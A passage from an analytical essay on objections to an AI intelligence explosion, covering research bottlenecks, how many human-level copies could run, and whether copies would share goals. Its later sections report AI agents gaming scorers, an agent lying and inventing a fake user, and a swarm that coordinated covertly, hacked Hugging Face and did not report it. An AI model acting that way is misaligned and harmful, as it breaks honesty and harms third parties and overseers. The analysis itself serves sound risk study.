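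The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold speed-up is already large enough to count as an intelligence explosion. The example rules out only further acceleration, and only while the unautomated share of tasks stays at a tenth. If that share fell to a hundredth, the limit would rise to a hundredfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a limit that moves in this way. As AI takes over some research tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones. With unlimited AI labour, research effort could rise by a factor of:

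(1 / share of tasks that only people can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. Thorstad's example uses the strictest case, where σ is zero and progress on one task cannot make up for another at all. Automating nine tenths of the tasks then raises research effort at most tenfold. A little flexibility between tasks raises this limit a lot. When σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370-fold. Progress would speed up by less than effort if researchers duplicated one another's work.

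In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates every research task, but an explosion can still happen if the share of tasks AI does and the work it does per unit of compute both grow fast enough. If the share grows too slowly, the remaining human work holds progress back. If work per unit of compute grows too slowly, a fixed stock of chips has to spread too little AI labour over more and more tasks. Fast growth in one cannot make up for slow growth in the other.

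Tadepalli used recent trends to estimate rates of return for the range of tasks AI can do and for efficiency, both of which must exceed 1 for an explosion. The central estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. Both ranges of uncertainty include values below 1, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, so if recent trends continue, hard-to-automate tasks are probably not the tightest limit. But the estimate relies on how quickly AI has progressed to longer software and research tasks, which might not reveal tasks that stay hard to automate because they require something else, such as good judgement about which questions to pursue. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, so the 49 percent is not an overall probability of an explosion.

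### How much AI research does AI do now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their AI research and development AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that its model Claude led 26 percent of this work at the company in August 2026, with only high-level human supervision. The share was 1 percent in March, according to Chan and colleagues.

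OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how often AI agents succeed at research tasks that staff give them. In October, the agents, working without help, completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Performance varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

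These figures support the bottleneck objection as a description of the present. If the work Claude led in August had taken no time and everything else had gone at its old speed, research would have run only about 35 percent faster. This is a crude calculation, since a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time, and AI also helps people with the work they still lead. The objection is weaker as a forecast, because the automated share went from almost nothing to a quarter in five months. The limit on the speed-up rises slowly at first and then very steeply as that share approaches 100 percent, so the forecast depends on whether the last tenth of the work is hard to automate, which nobody has data on.

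Cunningham and colleagues consider a hypothetical AI system that uses its compute on two algorithms, only one of which AI is good at improving. Progress speeds up as that algorithm needs less compute, then stalls when the other accounts for nearly all the compute still used. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts", with the largest gains where results are easy to check.

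### Has the loop become self-sustaining?

The same paper proposes a threshold for what its authors call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to keep speeding up AI progress, without any growth in human labour or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one scale. The argument runs as follows:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling effort has gone with about a doubling of efficiency.
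2. Each doubling of efficiency raises the score of the best systems by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, which works out at about 15 percent more effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, the gain was about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain, so they conclude that AI progress has not become self-sustaining.

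The true figure is probably below 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and the estimate covers people's productivity at their own tasks, which are only part of research effort. But 9 percent is an average, and the latest gains were probably larger than the earlier ones.

The threshold is uncertain too. Its calculation is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but another estimate in the same paper is tenfold. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the rough estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The most reasonable reading of these numbers is that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they are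 too rough to show how far away it is. Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not reached it and that the gap is probably closing, but they rely on the same calculation.

### The time each round takes

Even if researchers were unlimited and AI did every task, each round of improvement would still take time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the usual growth equations hide this because they treat improvement as continuous. AI improves in steps, because researchers must develop a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time.

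Many models of an intelligence explosion, including Bostrom's, have a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability becomes infinite. Nobody takes that date literally, but the asymptote makes growth in these models so sudden. Ord proves that an asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generations that take one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on all fit into two years, but generations that take one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on don't fit into any finite period, because their total grows without limit.

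If every round of improvement takes a fixed time, AI software cannot become infinitely better in a finite time, even if each round brings a larger improvement than the last. Suppose that each round takes three months and that successive rounds multiply the software's performance by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The time per doubling falls from three months to under two weeks, but only four rounds fit into a year, so the year's total improvement is still finite.

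But they can add up to a great deal. In this example, the software is more than 32,000 times better after a year. Ord's proof therefore removes the asymptote without showing that progress would be slow. Growth can keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite, and he thinks this is much more likely than growth towards an asymptote.

How short the rounds could become depends on what AI is improving. Redesigning the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by finding methods that reach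 the same ability with less training, but there is no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

Ord considers it plausible that automation would first shorten the rounds, accelerating growth, until they reached some minimum length. Growth would then continue at a high, steady rate and finally level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. This is a serious problem for hypotheses that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but it is much less reassuring about safety. Ord warns that even if AI only made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress and many of the same dangers.

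In his analysis, whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, so a threshold measured over a short period can neither establish nor rule out an explosion. For the same reason, the finding that AI progress was not self-sustaining in 2026 is only weak evidence about whether it will be in 2028.

### Chip plants, energy and materials

The rounds that involve hardware are the slowest. To make better chips, or more of them, people must mine materials, build factories and specialised equipment, and generate and distribute large amounts of energy. Thorstad accepts that AI could speed up these processes, but finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow one can delay the rest. Physical limits also make chips harder to improve. Packing more transistors into the same area increases the energy that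 flows through a circuit, which can overheat it, and the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as a typical atom. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars.

Proponents of an explosion largely accept this. Chan and colleagues focus on software because better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction, while companies can use improved software almost immediately. Slow factories are therefore a strong objection to an explosion that depends on new hardware, but not to one that runs on existing chips, unless software progress itself needs more chips.

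The argument again depends on σ. If labour and compute are complements, AI researchers soon learn all they can from the available chips and have to wait for more, which depend on factories, power supplies and planning permission. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026. They add that the economy may grow too slowly to pay for ever larger investments. Delays like these matter much less if labour and compute are good substitutes.

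A limited supply of chips would not stop AI progress, and AI might still improve at something like today's pace. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. According to The Decoder, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their own successors.

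These limits all affect how fast AI improves. A shortage of chips for experiments, a research task that only people can do, a three-month training run or an unfinished factory can delay the next model, and any of them could delay the first human-level one. But none of them makes an existing model less capable. A model that can already do a skilled person's remote work can do it whether its successor arrives in three months or in ten years.

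## Do research bottlenecks limit the number of human-level copies?

How many copies of a human-level model can run at once depends on how much computing power its owner has, what share goes to running the model, and how much each copy uses. Slow research, scarce chips and slow construction affect how these quantities change from year to year, but they have much less effect on how many copies can run in the first week.

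### Training costs and running costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, short chunks that are often whole words. In training, a computer runs the model on trillions of tokens. For each token, it calculates the model's prediction and then works backwards to adjust the weights. Together, these steps take roughly three times as much computation as the prediction alone. Running the trained model requires only the prediction step.

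Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. Over the next 90 days, the same chips could generate up to 45 trillion tokens, or 500 billion a day. Epoch AI estimates that a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, so the chips could match the thinking of about two million people. The true number would be lower, because chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a similar estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could then run "millions" of copies of it.

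### Estimates of the first population

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies comes from a 2022 Cold Takes post that predates ChatGPT, and it is now mainly of historical interest. He worked from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI might need. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations (single calculations) and that one copy would need 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or a little over 300 million years of work by one copy.

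The number of copies that the machines used for training could run at once depends on how long the training took. They could run about 300 million if it took a year, and more than a billion if it took three months. Three hundred million is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and about 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

That number is large mainly because Karnofsky assumed a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 performed about 10^25 operations a day. They would need about 270 years to perform 10^30 operations. If each copy needs as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, those chips would support only about 1.2 million copies. If human-level AI needs much less training than he assumed, it could arrive sooner, but the chips that trained it would support far fewer copies than he calculated.

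Later estimates start from hardware that exists. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Epoch AI calculated as follows:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used about 44 percent of it to run models.
2. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a central figure of 19 trillion.
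3. At 240,000 tokens per working day, the speed of human thought, 19 trillion tokens would be the work of about 80 million people.
4. GPT-5 actually used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would be the work of only 2.4 to 24 million people.
5. Combining both conversions gives a central estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

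Epoch AI compared its token-based estimate of 7 million workers with one from an older method, which divides the available computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips equal only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own, but it is only 70 times smaller. The brain-based figure may be far too low, since nobody knows how many operations a brain performs, or whether software needs as many to do the same work. But the token-based figure comes from tasks that AI can already do, and the remaining tasks may take more computation.

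Chan and colleagues apply Epoch AI's method to AI researchers. They take OpenAI's output as 10^13 tokens a day and one researcher's daily work as 5 × 10^5 tokens, which gives 20 million researchers. If the tokens per researcher could be off by a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The 5 × 10^5 figure is the average number of tokens that models produced in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. A model can write that many tokens and still fail, so the average isn't quite the number needed to match a person's eight hours of work.

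| Computing power | Needs of one worker | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 operations (a hypothetical training run) | 10^14 operations a second | 300 million for a year |
| 10^25 operations a day | 10^15 operations a second, from the brain | 100,000 |
| 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 tokens a day, from the speed of thought | 80 million |
| 19 trillion tokens a day | 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day, from software tasks | 2.4 to 24 million |
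| 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 tokens a day, from AI research tasks | 20 million |

A single company's chips could therefore support a workforce that most likely numbers in the millions or tens of millions, if a human-level model takes about as much compute to run as today's models. Even 100,000 would be about ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies. But 20 million is only 0.4 percent of the world's working-age population, so one company could run far fewer AIs in the first week on its present hardware than Karnofsky pictures, which is about as many AIs as people.

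The world's total supply of chips is much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, worked out how many chips the industry could make from the high-speed memory due to ship from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits chip production. They concluded that this hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents at once on today's most capable models. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the range as 33 to 171 million. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion with cheaper models. No single developer controls all of this hardware, and delays in building data centres could keep some of it idle for a while.

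### What slow research leaves alone

None of these estimates includes a feedback loop. If AI research stopped completely once a company had finished a human-level model, the company would still have its chips the next day and could run as many copies as if research had continued. Diminishing returns, a shortage of compute for experiments and three-month training runs can all delay the model, but the company would still have the chips to run copies of it when it was finished.

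A delay could make the first population of copies larger. Karnofsky points out that his numbers grow if human-level AI arrives later. If hard research problems delayed human-level AI by two years, and the world's chip stock kept up the 3.3-fold annual growth that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, about eleven times as much hardware would be available to run it. Physical constraints have the opposite effect. If planning disputes or a shortage of memory plants or power stations slow the growth of the chip stock, fewer copies can run, no matter when human-level AI arrives.

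So it matters which bottleneck a critic has in mind. A shortage of good ideas delays human-level AI but lets hardware accumulate, while a shortage of chips could both delay human-level AI and reduce the number of copies.

### How the population would grow

Karnofsky thinks the first copies' earnings and research could raise their number to billions. Research bottlenecks and physical limits do affect this later growth.

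Money can quickly buy a bigger share of the existing chips, but the total can grow only as fast as the industry can build more. Earnings per copy might also fall as the number of copies grows. For example, ten million copies of an excellent artificial trader would compete for the same profits, even if one copy alone could make a fortune.

The population could grow quickly even if the copies contributed nothing to research. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. If a company's capacity grew at the same rate, 20 million copies would become more than 400 million in two years. Human engineers and factories achieved this rate without an intelligence explosion, but nobody knows how long they can sustain it.

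Efficiency research is where the growth models come in. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that several recent models, despite their subject, do not really describe growth in intelligence. They assume an AI that can already do research as well as a person, and then let A measure only how efficiently its software runs. The amount of AI labour is:

L = C × A

Here C is the computing power available and L is the labour it provides. With C fixed, a rise in A means more labour at the same level of ability. Ord therefore calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He thinks the models may understate what could happen, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

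His remark changes what the dispute over r is about, because in these models r determines whether the number of human-level workers grows at an accelerating rate. Showing that r is below 1 would therefore limit the human-level argument too, but only by ruling out acceleration, since the number of workers would still grow.

A calculation with illustrative values, not estimates, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose l (the returns to adding researchers) is 0.8 and b (the rate at which ideas get harder to find) is 1.01, so r is about 0.79, and suppose efficiency takes 4.5 months to double the first time.

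1. The difference l − b is −0.21, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.21, or about 0.86.
2. Each doubling therefore takes about 1.157 times as long as the one before.
3. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1.157^9 − 1) / 0.157 months, which is about 78 months, or six and a half years.
4. Nine doublings multiply the number of copies by 512.

The next table compares this case with the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use and with a more pessimistic case in which l is 0.5.

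| Growth in copies | r = 1.39 | r = 0.79 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 13 months | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 64-fold | 15 months | 3.3 years | 6.5 years |
| 512-fold | 17 months | 6.5 years | 20 years |

If returns to research (r) are 0.79, there is no explosion, but 20 million copies still become 320 million in under two years and about 10 billion in six and a half years, on the original chips. Even if r is 0.50, the population grows 16-fold in less than three years. Low returns to research slow the later doublings most, and a population of hundreds of millions needs only the first few.

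The calculation omits several factors that would slow growth. It treats every software improvement as a reduction in running costs, but its 4.5-month figure is for training efficiency, which may improve at a different rate from running efficiency. It assumes that a 500-fold gain is possible, which no one has shown. It also ignores the compute needed for experiments. If extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments, as in the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's models, a larger workforce would not speed up efficiency gains. Most of the growth in copies would then have to come from new chips and whatever research those chips allow.

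### The price of the first human-level system

Heavy use of inference compute, the computing power used to run a finished model, could shrink the first population more than any of this. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer, which uses more inference compute. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference compute on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much compute in the main training stage. If developers reach human level by increasing inference compute 100-fold, the chips that trained the model can do only 1 percent as many tasks at once, which would reduce 20 million workers to 200,000.

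Such a system might at first cost more than the people it could replace. Companies would then have little reason to run it widely, and Ord suggests that safety researchers could study it, or show it to political leaders, before it changed the world much. High running costs also make a stolen model less useful, because the thief has to pay them too. In another of Karnofsky's scenarios, people deliberately run few copies, but one breaks into servers and copies itself. If copies are expensive to run, it would have to find a lot of hardware to build up a large population.

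*Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the point to Karnofsky's several hundred million copies. OpenAI's o3 model, at its most powerful setting, cost about $3,000 per task on a test of visual reasoning. If the first human-level systems are that expensive, the post argues, Karnofsky's scenario becomes "much less plausible". In a reply, the writer Gwern argued that developers need not sell the expensive version. They can have it solve hard problems at great length, then train a new model on the successful solutions so that it finds such answers cheaply. DeepMind's Go programs improved this way, and the final version played at a superhuman level with only a little search.

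Ord also takes this possibility seriously, and treats heavy use of inference during training as a separate scenario with different consequences. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and Go. Another commenter on the post doubted that it would carry over to tasks such as summarising a book, where it is hard to tell whether more thinking has improved the answer. A model might therefore do some of a skilled person's work cheaply while the rest stayed expensive.

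Applying the whole 100-fold reduction to the recent estimates would also count some of it twice, because Epoch AI measured the tokens that GPT-5 used, and GPT-5 already reasons at length. The reduction applies more fully to Karnofsky's estimate, which he made before models that reason at length existed.

Estimates of what AI agents cost seem to conflict. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's measurements to estimate the cost of agents for each hour of human work they replace. At their most economical, the agents cost from $0.40 to $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, they cost far more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as agents took on longer tasks,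 though he warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high. He also inferred the costs from a chart of how performance rises with spending, not from the cost of a typical success. Epoch AI gives a much lower estimate of $1 to $10 for GPT-5 to do an hour of human work, provided it can do the task.

Since 2023, the cost of AI that performs at a given level has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, according to Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and they attribute a substantial part of this to software.

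Both trends can be real because Ord measured the most capable systems, whose abilities keep rising, while the falling prices are for a fixed level of ability. Human level is fixed, so if the first human-level system were very expensive, cheaper ones would follow. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a 100-fold cost penalty would disappear in about 22 months. High running costs are therefore more likely to delay a large population of copies than to prevent one.

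But how long the postponement lasts depends on research, so diminishing returns can affect even the early population. If efficiency gains become harder to find, the model could stay expensive for many years. The price data come from tests that developers compete to do well on, and the cost of long, loosely defined work may fall more slowly.

### Are these really workers?

The figures of 7 million and 20 million "workers" are based on token counts and don't describe what AI does now. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page. This result mostly counts against the claim that human-level AI has arrived. Once a model can do a skilled person's job, the remaining uncertainty is how many tokens the job takes.

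The figures also measure work done, which can differ a lot from the number of copies running. Ord reports Amodei's estimate that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, 24 hours a day instead of eight, does the work of 30 people, so fewer than 700,000 such copies could do the work of 20 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Those copies are superintelligent, so the forecast doesn't apply directly to the human-level argument, but it shows that relatively few copies can supply an enormous amount of labour.

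In that forecast, the copies use only 6 percent of the company's computing power, because the company also needs chips for training, experiments and customers. OpenAI's chips were also in use in 2025, when ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. A company that wanted 20 million artificial researchers would have to turn customers away. But the human-level argument depends on how many copies are running, whoever they work for. If customers switch from an old model to a new human-level one, the copies that serve them count too. Those copies may be less dangerous than the others, since many would exist only long enough to answer one question and would have no chance to carry out a plan. Paying customers also give companies a reason to buy more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all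 of 2023.

Copies can also duplicate each other's work, as when a thousand of them search the same program for the same security flaw. Trammell's parallelisation limit therefore restricts how fast the population can improve its own efficiency, but it matters little for copies spread across many firms, which is how a company selling AI labour would want to use them.

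## Would the copies share harmful goals and act together?

Twenty million copies that do what their users ask are just a very large workforce. To threaten humanity, they would have to pursue aims that people would reject, and enough of them would have to act together. These are the misalignment and joint-action premises of the human-level argument, and neither is about how fast AI improves.

### Where an AI's aims come from

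An AI system gets whatever aims it has from training. Diminishing returns, scarce experiment compute and slow factories affect how soon developers can train the next system, but they don't change how the current one is disposed to act. The objections to an intelligence explosion therefore barely weaken the misalignment premise.

Research bottlenecks do affect this risk indirectly. By slowing progress, they give people longer to notice and correct bad aims. They may also weaken one source of misalignment. Chan and colleagues warn that when AI systems do most AI research, misaligned ones could "poison" the development of their successors, while people lose the expertise needed to find and fix the problem. This could happen without an explosion, but an explosion would produce many generations of successors in a short time.

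A shortage of training data could have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already work around this by having a model attempt problems and learn from whether it succeeds. If scarce data makes developers do this more, progress may slow while training relies more heavily on automatic scores. This could make misalignment more likely, because the main reason researchers give for expecting it is that training rewards high scores.

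Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave this reason in lectures in Toronto in November 2026, hosted by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the two argued that training gives a system an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching it to help people. Developers want helpfulness, but training can only measure something like a person's rating or the number of tests a program passes. Helpful behavior usually scores well, but a false answer can too if it sounds convincing, and so can a program that rigs its own tests. In those cases, training strengthens the behavior that earned the score.

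Christiano's example was an agent (an AI system that acts through a computer, not just answers questions) built on Anthropic's Claude. The UK AI Security Institute had given it a challenge, and the maintainer of a piece of software was an obstacle to completing it. The agent lied to the maintainer, hid what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for it.

None of this requires more than human ability, but Hinton's other argument does. He compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an adult, and that comparison is much weaker when the system is about as clever as its supervisor. Part of the problem returns if there are enough copies, because a person might understand any single piece of work by a human-level system but could not read everything that millions of them produce.

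A system that games tests is already misaligned, but gaming a test is also far from trying to disempower humanity. The human-level argument needs the copies to have aims that set them against people in general and that last long enough to support a plan. A model that cares only about its score on the current task has no reason to influence what happens afterward, while one that valued high scores for their own sake over the long run would have a reason to control the grading and anyone able to overrule it. Researchers cannot yet tell which of these aims, if either, a given training process will produce.

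According to Patel's summary in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), Christiano himself expects better graders, and fixes for the flaws that let models cheat, to help for the next few generations of models. He has deeper doubts about superintelligence, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. If human-level AI arrives within those few generations, the fixes may work on the systems that the human-level argument is about. His forecasts, which include a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down, also rely on a rapid intelligence explosion. Someone who rejects the explosion can accept his account of training without accepting his forecasts.

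In another of the lectures, which Gibbs (2026) covers in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. A system may therefore behave well on an alignment test because it recognises the test, and behave differently outside it. Recognising the test gives it little reason to behave badly, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

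### Reasons to cooperate, and reasons not to

In his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky assumes that AIs would cooperate without arguing for it, even when he considers an objection about the balance of power. The objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them can bring down civilisation. He replies that this balance doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate. In that case, he writes, the comparison that matters is between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

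That follows from Karnofsky's assumption, but the objection is to that assumption. If half the AIs help people defend themselves, it is wrong to count them all on one side. Karnofsky also pictures the copies mostly behaving well until they see a chance to win, like a population before a revolution, which requires patience as well as cooperation.

There are good reasons to expect copies to cooperate more easily than people do. They share the same weights, so they tend to react similarly to a proposal, and each can predict well what the others will do. They can also exchange a lot of information quickly. Trammell adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, will presumably not be tempted to leave and start a rival company. Developers are also working to make copies cooperate, because teams of agents can do more useful work than single agents. Trammell cites Anthropic's development of agent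 teams as an example.

But two copies with the same weights can want different things. Suppose each copy wants its own task to get a high score. The copies have the same disposition, but each cares about a different task, much as two selfish twins each care about their own bank account. The copies will cooperate when both gain and stop when cooperating would lower their own scores. If each copy instead wants AI systems in general to escape human control, they share a goal, and any of them could reasonably make sacrifices for it. The joint-action premise is much easier to defend if training produces this second kind of goal.

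A copy's behavior also depends on its instructions and the text it has read so far. One copy may be keeping a company's accounts while another searches the same company's network for intruders. If the model pursues its assigned tasks stubbornly, the second copy might work hard to stop any plot. Models from rival developers also have different weights. Similar training could give them similar faults, but two models that both cheat on tests don't necessarily have a reason to cooperate.

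### The Hugging Face incident

Until recently there was little evidence about how large groups of copies behave. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. Between 30 and 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist even when a task looked impossible, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. Many agents looked for ways to cheat, and some of these found one another.

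In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had communicated without permission on an improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

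The attack was a by-product of the cheating. The agents hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An AI classifier read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer. It judged that this was the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and that about 30 percent mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. It listed helping other agents as a reason for only 21. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

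The incident is strong evidence that copies can act together. Nobody had told these agents to form a group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs across the group. The agents appointed owners for shared resources and let one another veto risky plans, and they usually respected the vetoes. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90 percent of them joined in.

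Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, but they often had little to lose. Many believed that the scorer would fail them anyway, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. One with a large budget left hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its own prospects were perhaps "already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments backed out of a more ambitious version when its own turn came, because it put the risk to its task above 10 percent. This behavior is consistent with agents caring somewhat about the group and rather more about their own scores.

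Self-interest doesn't explain all of the cooperation, though. Wijk and colleagues found that agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and they noticed no free-riding. An OpenAI researcher suggested this was because the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. If so, developers could produce the cooperation that the human-level argument requires just by trying to build agents that work well together.

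The agents also didn't report the misconduct. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a person about it, and none in which an agent tried. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to report it. Their silence matters because a single informer could expose a plot, and large plots have more potential informers. If each copy independently had a one in 10,000 chance of telling someone, a group of 1,200 would keep its secret about 89 percent of the time, but a group of 20 million would produce about 2,000 informers. But copies of one model don't decide independently, so whatever keeps one silent will probably keep most of them silent in the same situation. For the same reason, a small change, such as an easy way to report misconduct, might turn thousands of them into informers at once.

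The incident is much weaker evidence that the copies would have the aims the human-level argument requires. These agents were trying to get a passing score. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". A few showed restraint. When one asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. But most agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway.

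Christiano, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), defines an AI takeover as one where AI systems are in charge and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The July attack fell far short of this. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The transcripts show that some agents still running puzzled over why their credentials had stopped working, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

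But the agents did not need an ambition to rule in order to do harm. They broke into a company that had nothing to do with their test, looking for clues about how OpenAI would grade it. A narrow aim can lead to broad misconduct if enough capable agents share it, so showing that AI systems have no ambition to rule is not enough to show that they are safe.

The evidence has other limits. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without some of its usual safeguards. The board also attracted agents already looking for ways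 to cheat. These were at most about 6 percent of the agents that OpenAI started. The others may never have found the board, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused.

The incident did not involve rival developers' models either. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so this kind of misconduct is not unique to OpenAI. But there is still no evidence that one company's agents would join another's in an attack, as they would have to in Karnofsky's picture of AIs around the world uniting against people.

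The investigation was also a small test of whether copies of a model would help the attackers when given a different job. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. These copies produced a great deal of evidence against the attackers. The investigators noticed no lying, though they were not confident they would have caught it. However, the copies were not impartial, because they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

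### Do limits on teamwork carry over?

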